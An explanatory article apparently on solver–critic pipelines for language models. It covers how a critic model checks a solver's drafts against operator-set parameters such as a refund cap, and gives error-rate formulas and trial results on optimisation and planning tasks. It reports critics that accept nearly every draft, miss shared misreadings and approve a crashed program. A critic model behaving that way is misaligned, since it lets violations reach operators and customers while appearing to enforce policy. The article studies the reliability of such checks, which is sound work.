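# Solver–critic pipelines for language models, and whether the critic enforces the policy parameters

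## How a solver–critic pipeline works

In a solver–critic pipeline, a language model in one role, the solver, writes an output, and a language model in a second role, the critic, checks it against stated requirements. The critic either accepts the output or sends it back for revision. The same model may play both roles under different instructions. Microsoft's developer guide *Use group chat orchestration* calls this a "maker-checker loop". Research papers also call the solver a generator, actor or proposer, and the critic a verifier, judge or reviewer.

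Operators, the companies or people who deploy a model, build such pipelines because first drafts often break rules. Many of these rules contain a value the operator has chosen, called a policy parameter, such as a spending cap, a word range or a required format. A constraint is one checkable requirement on an output, usually a rule containing a policy parameter. A violation is an output's failure to meet a constraint, whether or not anyone notices. The critic is also a language model, so it can misread a rule or miscount words, and adding one does not guarantee that outputs will obey the parameters.

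### A constructed example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A shop uses a model to draft replies to refund requests. Each reply is a JSON object, which is text organized into named fields that other programs can read. The fields contain a refund amount, the policy clause that justifies it, and a message to the customer.

| Constraint | Policy parameter | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
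| The reply is valid JSON with the three fields | the list of fields | code |
| The refund does not exceed the cap | 50 dollars | code |
| The message keeps to the word range | 80 to 120 words | code, once the operator has defined a word |
| The cited clause is on the approved list | 12 clauses | code |
| The reply does not admit liability | a rule in words, with no number | judgement |

A code check is an ordinary program that tests a constraint and gives the same answer every time. It can check the first four rows but not the last, because no list of forbidden words separates "we are sorry that your kettle leaked" from "our kettle ruined your worktop". Code can also only partly check some of the first four rows. It can confirm that clause 7 is on the list, but not that the clause is relevant to a late parcel, and it can read 50 in the amount field but miss an extra 20-dollar voucher promised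 in the message.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) separates hard constraints, which concern correctness, from soft ones such as style and preference. The liability rule doesn't fit either category well, because it is as binding as the cap but applying it requires reading the message.

### The loop

*A2utoLPBench* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of optimisation problems written in plain English, defines the loop formally with three actions. Let *T* be the task, here the customer's complaint and the shop's rules, and let *K* be the maximum number of rounds the operator allows.

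1. Propose: the solver reads *T* and writes a first draft, *y*₁.
2. Audit: the critic reads *T* and the current draft *y*ₖ, and returns a verdict *V*ₖ with a short reason *r*ₖ.
3. Refine: if the verdict is a rejection and *k* is still below *K*, the solver writes *y*ₖ₊₁ with *T* and the reason in front of it, and the critic audits again.

The loop stops when the critic accepts an output or after *K* rounds. In each round, the solver writes or revises an output and the critic reviews it, so a limit of three rounds means at most three drafts and three reviews, or six model calls.

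Suppose the solver first offers a refund of 65 dollars in a message of 95 words. The critic rejects it and reports that the refund exceeds the cap. The second draft offers 50 dollars but adds an apology for the smaller sum, which brings the message to 131 words, so the critic rejects it for length. The third draft trims the apology and passes. The critic has to check every constraint in every round because fixing one violation can easily introduce another.

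Nowicki and Bhat (2026) describe a similar real run in *Outcomes*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic. A model wrote a cited brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, and a second model role, the grader, checked it against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for the electricity charges that depend on peak demand, and because it cited a news article for an operator's losses when the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly filing with the regulator. It rejected the second draft for citing a press release from the regulator's own site, where it had been filed as an exhibit. The third draft passed, after about 13 minutes in all. Nowicki and Bhat attribute both rejections to the rubric's wording, because the task given to the writer asked only for coverage of these topics, and either draft would have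 satisfied it.

### Where the design came from

The parts of this loop were introduced separately. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a prompt meant to elicit harmful content, criticise its own answer under a written principle, and then rewrite the answer. They ran four critique–revision pairs on each of 182,831 prompts, drew the principle at random from a set of 16 each time, and used the revisions as training data. The process included no verdict, and the number of revisions was fixed in advance. On inspection, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without a critique. An output can therefore improve after an incorrect critique, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to the critic.

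*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) moved the loop from training to inference and added a stopping condition. One model drafts, comments and refines under three different prompts, for at most four iterations, with all earlier drafts and comments kept in its context. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats *Self-Refine* as a standard example of using extra computation when a model answers.

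*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the review between two components. An Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score into written advice. The solver usually keeps the last one to three pieces of advice and tries again until the Evaluator marks the result correct. On some tasks the Evaluator was a hand-written rule or a comparison with the known answer, so not all of *Reflexion*'s successes can be credited to model review. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) found that every model they tried was unreliable at validating its own results, and they gave the reviewer a search engine and a code interpreter.

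The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. In an actor–critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates their value, the total reward to expect from that point on. The training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the actor's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In a solver–critic pipeline, the critic reads a finished output and returns a judgement in words, and no weights change. Shinn and colleagues drew this contrast for their own method, and listed the lack of a formal guarantee of success among its drawbacks. "Policy parameters" also has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where the policy is the rule by which the actor chooses actions and its parameters are the actor's weights. Here the term refers to the 50-dollar cap and the operator's other settings.

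### When the rounds run out

If the critic still rejects the draft at round *K*, the operator can release it anyway, withhold it, or pass the case to a person.

When the loop reaches its limit, the early research systems release the last draft even if the critic hasn't approved it. *Self-Refine* returns the last draft as its output. The algorithm from Gou and colleagues reviews and revises each draft, but returns the final revision without reviewing it. Ren and colleagues do review the last draft, but a rejected draft still counts as the answer, and the rejection serves as a warning of low confidence. In their question-answering experiments, Gou and colleagues also stopped the loop early if two corrections in a row left the answer unchanged, as would happen with a solver that wrote 65 dollars every time.

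Current products leave the caller to decide whether to use the output. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a beta feature that allows three rounds by default and 20 at most. When the rounds run out, the result is "max_iterations_reached" and the agent gets one closing turn, without further evaluation. None of the listed end states deletes or locks the files the agent wrote, so the operator's program has to check the result before using them.

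Withholding unapproved answers is the stricter option. The system that Gundawar and colleagues tested allows ten rounds and releases a plan only if all its critics, which were code checks, approve it. This leaves many requests unanswered. On a benchmark of 180 travel-planning queries, their pipeline with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, produced an approved plan for 23.89% of them.

For the third course, guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts AI agents' actions by impact and reversibility into those that run on their own, those that notify a person and those that wait for approval. It advises against approval queues that have no timeout or fallback. In the refund pipeline, staff would see only the replies that the critic kept rejecting, so any violations it accepted would go straight to the customer.

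The choice affects whether the critic can enforce the refund cap. If the pipeline releases the draft at the revision limit, the critic can delay a 65-dollar refund by two revisions but cannot stop it.

### Errors, repairs and enforcement

A critic's false acceptance rate is the share of violating outputs that it accepts, such as the 65-dollar refund. Its false rejection rate is the share of compliant outputs that it rejects. For example, it may read "may not exceed 50 dollars" as "less than 50", or count 124 words in a 118-word message. Repair success, which depends on the solver as much as on the critic, is the share of rightly rejected outputs that the next revision makes compliant with every constraint. The 131-word draft above therefore counts as a failed repair, even though the solver fixed the refund.

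The share of outputs that the critic accepts is the figure an operator sees most readily, but it does not show any of these rates. For example, three hypothetical critics might each review the same 1,000 first drafts of refund replies, 200 of which contain a violation.

| Critic | Accepts, of 200 violating | Accepts, of 800 compliant | Acceptance rate | Violations among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
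| Accepts everything | 200 | 800 | 100% | 20% |
| Accepts four in five at random | 160 | 640 | 80% | 20% |
| Applies the rules, with some errors | 40 | 760 | 80% | 5% |

A critic that accepts every draft has the highest possible acceptance rate, and two critics with the same rate can let through very different shares of violations. The acceptance rate is *a* = *vF* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *R*), where *v* is the share of drafts with a violation, *F* is the false acceptance rate and *R* is the false rejection rate. The operator observes *a* but doesn't know *v*, *F* or *R* until someone independently establishes which drafts comply.

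Some critics do approve nearly everything. Nowicki and Bhat write that "the default failure mode is a grader that approves everything". If the rubric is loosely worded, the grader can skim the text, confirm that it mentions a topic, and pass most of the writer's first drafts without opening a source. Madaan and colleagues met the same problem in school-level mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, though the model solved 74.8% of the problems at the first attempt. If both figures cover the same answers, about 25% were wrong and at most 6% drew any complaint, so the false acceptance rate was at least 76%. The loop raised the score by 0.2 points. "Accepted" would mean the same as "correct" only if the critic never accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Ren and colleagues state this assumption openly for their own analysis, then show that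 it fails, in one instance because a critic accepted a program that had printed nothing.

Enforcement is a reduction of violations among released outputs that comes from verdicts which follow the parameters set. The second half of that definition excludes a good deal. Suppose the solver's second drafts are simply better than its first ones. Then even the critic that decides at random will lower the number of violations, because it sends some bad drafts back for another try. Madaan and colleagues measured something close to this when they had ChatGPT speed up computer programs. The model improved 23.9% of the programs in one pass, 24.8% when it rewrote repeatedly without feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback along the lines of "improve the efficiency of the code", and 27.5% with specific feedback. More than half of the gain was there before the feedback identified any particular fault. (Tasks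 differ: when the model had to reverse the sentiment of a review, rewriting without feedback achieved nothing.)

A simple test of the refund pipeline is to lower the cap to 30 dollars and submit a reply that offers 45. A critic that accepted this reply under the old cap should now reject it. If it still accepts the reply, it is not enforcing the cap, even if the replies have improved in other ways.

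### Choices in building the critic

The operator first has to decide whether the solver and critic share a model. *Self-Refine* uses one model throughout, and the grader in Anthropic's product runs on the same model as the writer. Sharing a model is convenient, but a model that miscounts 131 words as 118 while writing may make the same mistake while reviewing. The critic may also show own-error acceptance, meaning that it accepts wrong outputs from its own model more readily than wrong outputs from other models.

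The solver and critic can use the same model in separate conversations. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that this keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing the grader. The evidence that separation helps is thin. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. A review in a fresh conversation scored 28.6%, clearly ahead of a second review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7%. After Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified, the fresh review was not clearly ahead of a single review in the original conversation, which scored 27.1%. Reviewers missed more than 70% of the errors in every condition. The fresh reviewer also saw only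 the finished text, whereas a critic that enforces a cap must at least know the cap. In the closest condition to that, a fresh reviewer who also had the original instructions scored 23.8%.

The critic may return one overall verdict or one for each constraint. Ren and colleagues ask for a single verdict on six kinds of error. The grader in Anthropic's product scores every criterion independently, so the solver has specific failures to repair and the operator can see which rule is causing trouble. But if any one verdict can reject the reply, separate verdicts can increase wrongful rejections. Five verdicts that each wrongly reject 2% of compliant replies will together reject nearly 10%, if their errors are independent.

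Finally, the critic needs an instruction for cases of doubt, and published designs disagree on what it should be. Ren and colleagues tell the critic to accept when unsure, since false alarms waste the solver's rounds. Nowicki and Bhat want the critic to produce concrete evidence before it passes anything, because excess strictness adds a round, while excess leniency ends the loop with the bad version in place. Their reasoning seems to fit a refund cap better, although it understates the harm a false rejection can do. When the critic rejects a compliant reply, the solver has to redraft it, and the next draft may be worse. If the pipeline releases the reply at the round limit without a last review, the customer could receive that worse draft.

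## What probability theory says about review

How much a critic reduces violations depends on the solver's violation rate *v*, the critic's false acceptance rate *m* (for "missed") and its false rejection rate *f*. These rates divide the drafts into four groups, shown here for *v* = 0.2, *m* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.05.

| Draft | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | *vm* = 0.06 | *v*(1 − *m*) = 0.14 |
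| Compliant | (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*) = 0.76 | (1 − *v*)*f* = 0.04 |

The share of violations among accepted outputs, *q*, comes from the column of acceptances:

*q* = *vm* / (*vm* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*))

In the example, a critic that misses three violations in ten still cuts the share of violations from 20% to 7.3% (0.06 / 0.82).

The formula is easier to follow in odds. Before review, the odds that a draft violates a constraint are *v* / (1 − *v*), and acceptance multiplies them by *m* / (1 − *f*). If *m* equals 1 − *f*, as it does for a critic that decides at random, the share stays at *v*. In the example, false acceptances matter much more than false rejections. Halving *m* to 0.15 lowers *q* to 3.8%, while quadrupling *f* to 0.2 raises *q* only to 8.6%.

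The same critic also gives very different results with different solvers. With *v* = 0.9 and the critic unchanged, 74% of accepted outputs contain a violation. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that search for new knowledge, describes an extreme case in which few new valid results remain and even a small false acceptance rate can make most new acceptances invalid. An operator who knows only the critic's error rates therefore can't tell how many violations will reach customers.

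### Fresh attempts

Suppose the solver starts again after each rejection, each new draft is independent of the last, and the three rates are the same for every task. The critic accepts 82% of drafts, so it accepts one within three rounds in 1 − 0.18³ = 99.4% of tasks. More tasks end with an accepted output, but the share of violations among accepted outputs is 7.3% in every round, because each draft goes through the same review.

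*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that the verifier accepts something, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. More samples raise the first factor towards 1 but don't change the second, so the chance of success can't exceed the second factor, here 92.7%.

But if the pipeline releases the last draft even after the critic has rejected it, rejected drafts go out along with the accepted ones. In the example, 0.14 / 0.18 = 78% of the rejected drafts contain a violation.

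| Round limit | Tasks with an accepted draft | Violations if the rest are withheld | Violations if the last draft is released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

If the pipeline allows only one round and releases the last draft even when the critic rejects it, review has no effect, because every first draft goes out. More rounds help by reducing the number of tasks that end in a rejection. They can't bring the share below 7.3% unless the critic's reasons help the solver write better drafts than it would by starting over.

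Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so the share does not stay constant. The solver tends to get easy tasks accepted in the first round, which leaves mostly hard tasks for later rounds, where more of its drafts are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this with programs that models wrote for HumanEval, a set of coding tasks. They used the benchmark's unit tests as the verifier and a larger test suite to check which accepted programs were correct.

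They also built a simple model of the process from figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the solver gets those right 87% of the time and the rest 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Wrong programs then make up 16% of acceptances on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third, even though the tests stay the same.

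If wrong acceptances do enough harm, it can then be better to stop early. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. Wrong acceptances increased much more gradually for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

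A similar pattern appears with mathematics problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier passed a solution, and had human experts re-mark a sample of the passed solutions. The experts found 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that re-marked solutions found far fewer errors, at most 24.4% in the hardest group. An operator who audits a critic with another model could therefore underestimate *q* considerably.

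### Several constraints

A reply usually has to satisfy several constraints at once, and small error rates add up. Suppose there are ten constraints, the solver violates each with probability 0.03, and the critic misses each violation with probability 0.3. Assume that all events are independent and that there are no false rejections. Without review, 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% of replies contain at least one violation.

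A reply passes the check on a given constraint if it complies (0.97) or if the critic misses the violation (0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009). Among replies that pass this check, 0.97 / 0.979 = 99.1% comply. Among replies that pass all ten checks, (0.97 / 0.979)¹⁰, or about 91.2%, comply with every constraint, so about 8.8% of accepted replies violate at least one. A report on any single constraint would show a violation rate below 1%.

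A false rejection rate of 2% on each constraint would hardly change the 8.8%, but the critic would reject 18% of fully compliant replies. If violations cluster, so that a reply that breaks one rule tends to break others, fewer replies contain a violation and the critic has more than one chance to reject each of them.

### Errors that coincide

The calculations so far treat the critic's misses as unrelated to what the solver got wrong. Suppose instead that the solver misreads a rule in 20% of tasks and the critic misreads it in 30%. If the misreadings are independent, both occur in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of tasks. If they have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

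0.06 + 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.115,

or about 11.5%. When the solver misreads the rule, the critic now misreads it too 57% of the time. If a shared misreading always leads to an accepted violation and *f* stays at 0.05, the share of violations among accepted outputs rises from 7.3% to 13.1%.

Neither role has become less accurate overall, so testing each role separately would not reveal the change. If a person planted violations unrelated to the solver's mistakes, the critic might still miss only 30% of them. Either own-error acceptance or an ambiguous rule that any reader is likely to get wrong would produce such a correlation.

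Shared errors can also persist from round to round. Suppose that on some tasks the solver misreads the rule and violates it in every draft, and the critic accepts each draft 90% of the time. The pipeline will release a violation on 90% of these tasks if it allows one round, 99% if it allows two, and 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% if it allows three, because each rejection leads to another faulty draft that the critic will probably accept. A pipeline that withheld a draft after the first rejection would release fewer violations on these tasks than one that kept trying.

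Adding critics runs into the same difficulty. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable parts, shows that each added critic multiplies the odds that an accepted draft is correct, if all critics must accept and their errors are independent given whether the draft is correct. Two critics like the one in the example would leave 2.4% of accepted outputs in violation, and three would leave 0.8%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking one answer repeatedly from sampling new answers, and warns that a learned judge's repeated agreement does not establish that the judge is sound.

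Iyengar measured how far real judges are from being independent, using eight language-model judges and 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about half the time. If the judges were independent, about 15% of wrong answers would get at least six acceptances out of eight, but a third of them did. Taking the majority of nine judge calls raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it cut acceptance by a quarter. Whether extra reviews help therefore depends on whether most judges can see what is wrong with a typical wrong answer.

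### A bound on the loop, and two checks of it

Ren and colleagues derive a guarantee for the whole loop. Let *p* be the solver's chance of a correct answer in a single attempt, *K* the round limit and *P*ₖ the chance that the answer released under that limit is correct. Then

*P*ₖ ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

The result rests on three assumptions:

- The critic accepts every correct answer (*f* = 0).
- The critic rejects every wrong answer (*m* = 0).
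- If all earlier rounds have failed, the next one succeeds with probability at least *p*.

Because the critic makes no errors, it accepts an answer exactly when the answer is correct, so the loop stops at the first correct answer. The loop fails only if every round produces a wrong answer. The probability of that is the product of the rounds' conditional failure probabilities, each given that all earlier rounds failed. By the last assumption, none of these probabilities exceeds 1 − *p*, so their product is at most (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

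Ren and colleagues tested the loop on optimisation problems and compared the bound with results at *K* = 3. On their largest generated problems, with DeepSeek-V4 as both solver and critic, *p* was 0.083, which gives a lower bound of 0.229 on the success rate. The observed rate was 0.333. On harder problems from an existing benchmark, with MiMo-V2.5 in both roles, *p* was 0.132 and the bound was 0.346, but the observed rate was only 0.245.

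Ren and colleagues blame the failure on critic errors in both directions. The 0.245 result does not prove this, because the failure of any one assumption could produce it. The table gives the size of error that would be enough to produce 0.245 if the other two assumptions held and *p* were 0.132 for every problem.

| Assumption that fails | What would produce 0.245 |
|---|---|
| The critic accepts every correct answer | It rejects 49% of them |
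| The critic rejects every wrong answer | It accepts 36% of them |
| Later rounds succeed at least as often as a single attempt | They succeed 6.7% of the time, not 13.2% |

The other evidence is inconclusive. The loop correctly answered every one of these problems that MiMo-V2.5 had answered correctly alone, so there is little sign of harmful false rejections, though the critic may have rejected correct drafts that the solver later recovered. The false acceptance of a program that had printed nothing occurred in a run with a different model as the solver.

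The comparison itself has two problems. First, the solver's prompt in the loop included a primer on common modelling mistakes, which the single-attempt runs used to estimate *p* did not have, so the solver's first-round success rate inside the loop may not have been 0.132. Second, the sample was small. The loop solved 13 of 53 problems, where the bound gives about 18, and the 95% confidence interval for the loop's success rate runs from roughly 15% to 38%, which includes the predicted value.

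Uneven difficulty is another possible cause, and it would break the bound even with a perfect critic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average of 27% of a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar obtained 61% using the solve rates of the individual problems. This figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of them. An average success rate therefore overstates what repetition can achieve, which makes the third assumption a strong one when *p* is an average over a benchmark.

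Passing the check is also weak evidence, because a loop with an unreliable critic can exceed the bound if the critic's feedback, or the primer, improves the solver's answers enough. Finding out which assumption fails requires keeping every draft and its verdict, independently establishing whether each draft was correct, and calculating *m*, *f* and the success rate for each round.

A different model drops the third assumption. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models a process that revises every answer and can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Let *c* be the chance that a correct answer stays correct after a revision, and *r* the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. If *A* is the accuracy before a revision, the accuracy after it is *Ac* + (1 − *A*)*r*. Over many rounds, the accuracy settles at *r* / (1 − *c* + *r*).

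With *c* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, for example, accuracy moves towards 67% from any starting point, so a solver that began at 80% would get worse with each revision. A critic can prevent some of this decline by accepting correct drafts, since the solver then does not revise them.

### Is checking easier than producing?

None of these formulas explains why a critic should work well, particularly one that runs on the same model as the solver. The usual justification is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the working premise of methods that generate candidates and then verify them.

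Checking a solution is thought to be easier than finding one because it requires less search. Solving a sudoku means finding a grid that satisfies all the rules, while checking a finished grid only means going through its rows, columns and boxes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this to reasoning, where a solver has to discover a consistent chain of deductions and a checker only has to test the chain in front of it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that anyone with a checker can in principle produce solutions by trying candidates until one passes, so the advantage of checking lies in the amount of search it avoids. Whether such a search can in general be avoided is the open question of P versus NP. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds that when the checker is only an approximate judge of quality, selecting with it raises average quality without guaranteeing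 a correct output.

This argument applies to some constraints better than others. A reply that has to fit five facts into 80 to 120 words may take several attempts to write, and counting its words afterwards involves no search. But to decide whether a sentence admits liability, or whether clause 7 covers a late parcel, the critic needs the same understanding of the rule as the solver. If the solver has misunderstood the rule, a critic on the same model gains little from not having to search.

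Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the claim measurable in *Mind the Gap*. Their generation–verification gap is the average quality of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before. When answers are either right or wrong and the verifier accepts or rejects them, the gap is *v* − *q*. In the example at the start of this section, it is 20 − 7.3 = 12.7 percentage points. The gap is positive whenever *m* is smaller than 1 − *f*, which is a low standard because the critic only has to accept compliant drafts more readily than violating ones.

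Even so, many models failed to meet it. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of several sizes and had the models score them. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or below with nearly every verification method, while medium and large models had positive gaps when they reasoned before scoring.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for all four sizes of Qwen-2, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact can neither state nor recognise it.

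The sudoku results are more surprising, because sudoku solutions are clearly easier to check than to find in theory. On four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of attempts and gained 17 points from filtering, while the three smaller versions gained essentially nothing. So a particular model may be unable to check answers even when checking is easy in theory. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and lacked the usual training to follow instructions, so the sizes at which a gap appears will have changed.

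The trivia result also needs some qualification, because a model can recognise a fact that it cannot yet state, depending on how often the fact appeared in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, and further training usually closed the gap. Frontier models showed a similar sequence on real share prices and basketball scores.

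After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact, the models generated the new answer but often classified both the new and old answers as correct. This would matter for a refund pipeline if the shop trained the critic on its rules. The experiment didn't test writing a new cap into the critic's instructions instead.

The gap also depends on which models generate and verify. When Song and colleagues used different models for the two roles, it grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, whose remaining errors were harder to detect. Iyengar found a related effect with fixed unit tests across 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stronger solvers make fewer errors, so *q* may still fall when an operator upgrades the solver, but by less than one would calculate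 from the old value of *m*.

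## Trials of complete pipelines

An operator who doesn't know a critic's error rates can still test the whole pipeline by running the solver alone and then with the critic on problems with known answers. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of the pipeline rather than of the critic alone, because the pipeline usually also gives the solver extra attempts, extra instructions or both.

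### Linear programs stated in words

Ren and colleagues ran such a trial on linear programs. A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some total, such as the lowest cost of a diet, within limits such as a minimum amount of protein. The limits are numbers in the text of the problem, like a refund cap in a written policy, and the solver has to account for every one in its answer.

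The solver writes a Python program and a sandbox runs it. The printed answer counts as correct if it lies within 1% of the reference. The critic sees the problem, the program and the printed output, and its prompt lists six faults to look for:

- rows and columns of the coefficient table swapped
- maximising where the problem asks for a minimum, or the reverse
- a missing or extra constraint
- a constraint that points the wrong way, such as "at most" for "at least"
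- a wrong bound on a variable
- numbers of an implausible size

The critic answers AGREE or DISAGREE, with AGREE as the preferred answer in cases of doubt, and the loop allows three rounds.

Ren and colleagues used the first 53 problems from each of three existing sets. The table gives the number solved.

| Solver | Critic | NL4OPT | MAMO easy | MAMO complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | none | 52 (98.1%) | 42 (79.2%) | 7 (13.2%) |
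| MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.5 | 48 (90.6%) | 44 (83.0%) | 13 (24.5%) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4 | 53 (100%) | 43 (81.1%) | 15 (28.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | none | 52 (98.1%) | 36 (67.9%) | 14 (26.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek-V4 | 52 (98.1%) | 38 (71.7%) | 18 (34.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | MiMo-V2.5 | 52 (98.1%) | 39 (73.6%) | 16 (30.2%) |

Each problem is worth 1.9 percentage points, so most of these differences amount to only a few problems. The evidence of improvement is strongest for MiMo-V2.5 on MAMO complex. It solved six more problems with its own critic than it did alone, and eight more with the DeepSeek-V4 critic. In both cases it still solved every problem it had solved alone. If the loop made no difference, six changes would all be gains or all be losses only about 3% of the time. The two critics differ by two problems, which is too few to rank them.

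MiMo-V2.5 already solved almost every NL4OPT problem without a critic, and it solved four fewer with its own critic. Ren and colleagues attribute the loss to the critic's objections to code that was already correct. The same solver scored 53 out of 53 with the other critic, which fits that explanation, though a loss of four could also be due to chance.

Ren and colleagues then paired other solvers with the MiMo-V2.5 critic on MAMO complex. Kimi-K2.5 rose from 8 correct answers to 16, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 11 to 17, and Qwen3.5 from 11 to 15. GPT-5.4 fell from 8 to 7.

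The critic objected to GPT-5.4's work on 14 problems, and only two of those ended with a correct answer. On the other 12, GPT-5.4 repeated its error or wrote a program that crashed. Ren and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 revised too shallowly to use the criticism, at least with its reasoning mode off.

The counts also suggest that the critic was lenient. It accepted 39 first drafts without objection. GPT-5.4 got only seven problems right, two of them after an objection, so five of the accepted drafts were right and 34 were wrong. At most 48 first drafts were wrong, so the critic's false acceptance rate was at least 71%. The loop stopped when the critic accepted a draft, so better revision by the solver could not have corrected those 34.

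### A rescue and a failure

One of the problems that MiMo-V2.5 solved only with the DeepSeek-V4 critic had two protein limits, 88 and 144 grams. Without the critic, the solver wrote a program that included only one of them. With the critic, two drafts were rejected on the grounds that the program enforced only one protein limit and added an unnecessary bound on a variable. The third draft gave 23.84, which counted as correct against the reference answer of 24.

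The critic seems to have enforced a number in the text here, but the trace leaves some doubt. Ren and colleagues say the solver had kept the binding limit, the one that determines the best answer. Restoring a non-binding limit would not change the answer, so something else in the program probably changed too.

The reference answer may also assume whole portions of food, while the programs allow fractions. In two other diet problems whose traces Ren and colleagues describe, the solver's answers were 12.33 and 9.7 where the references were 13 and 10. If the references do assume whole portions, the rescued answer of 23.84 may have passed only because it falls within the 1% tolerance, and some of the "wrong" answers that the critic accepted may be less wrong than they look.

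The failure occurred with GPT-5.4 as solver and MiMo-V2.5 as critic. GPT-5.4 had correctly answered a problem with 5213 when working alone, but inside the loop it wrote a different program, which crashed and printed nothing. The critic returned AGREE, and the loop ended in the first round with no answer. The critic's instruction to agree when unsure may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek-V4 critic had the same instruction and rejected an empty output on another problem. The solver's prompt required a final line with the answer, and a program could have checked for that line.

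### How much the critic contributed

GPT-5.4 wrote a different program inside the loop because its instructions were different. The solver's prompt there began with the primer on modelling mistakes, which was about 1,200 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and also contained a worked example and the required last line. Ren and colleagues never ran the solver with the primer but without the critic, so they cannot separate the primer's effect from the critic's.

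Ren and colleagues describe traces from four of the eight problems that MiMo-V2.5 gained with the DeepSeek-V4 critic. In all four, the critic rejected at least one draft before the solver got the answer right. In one, the solver had assumed that goods could travel only directly from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage, and the critic pointed out that the problem allowed indirect routes. The primer, rather than the critic's feedback, may account for some of the other four gains.

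Extra attempts are another possible cause. The loop used roughly three to five times as many tokens as a single attempt, and only a run with a critic that rejected drafts at random would have measured the effect of the extra attempts.

### Planning puzzles

Earlier researchers had met the same difficulty in planning puzzles and dealt with it by replacing parts of the loop one at a time. Many of them used Blocksworld, in which a robot hand has to rearrange blocks on a table into a target pattern. Every action has preconditions. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on it. A plan is valid if it meets all the preconditions and reaches the target, and a code check called VAL can test whether it does.

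*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 40 of them in a single attempt, for 55 when it critiqued its own plans over up to 15 rounds, and for 88 when the plan validator VAL replaced it as critic. When the self-critique loop ended, GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones.

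The 38 out of 45 covers only final plans, nearly all of which the critic had accepted, because acceptance ends the loop. It is therefore not the chance that the critic accepts any given invalid plan. The solver wrote an average of 3.48 plans per problem, or 348 in all, and the critic accepted 92 of them. If most of the rejected plans were invalid, as seems likely, the critic accepted only around 13% of the invalid plans it saw. This still left 38 of the 100 problems with an invalid final plan, because the solver kept writing new plans until the critic accepted one.

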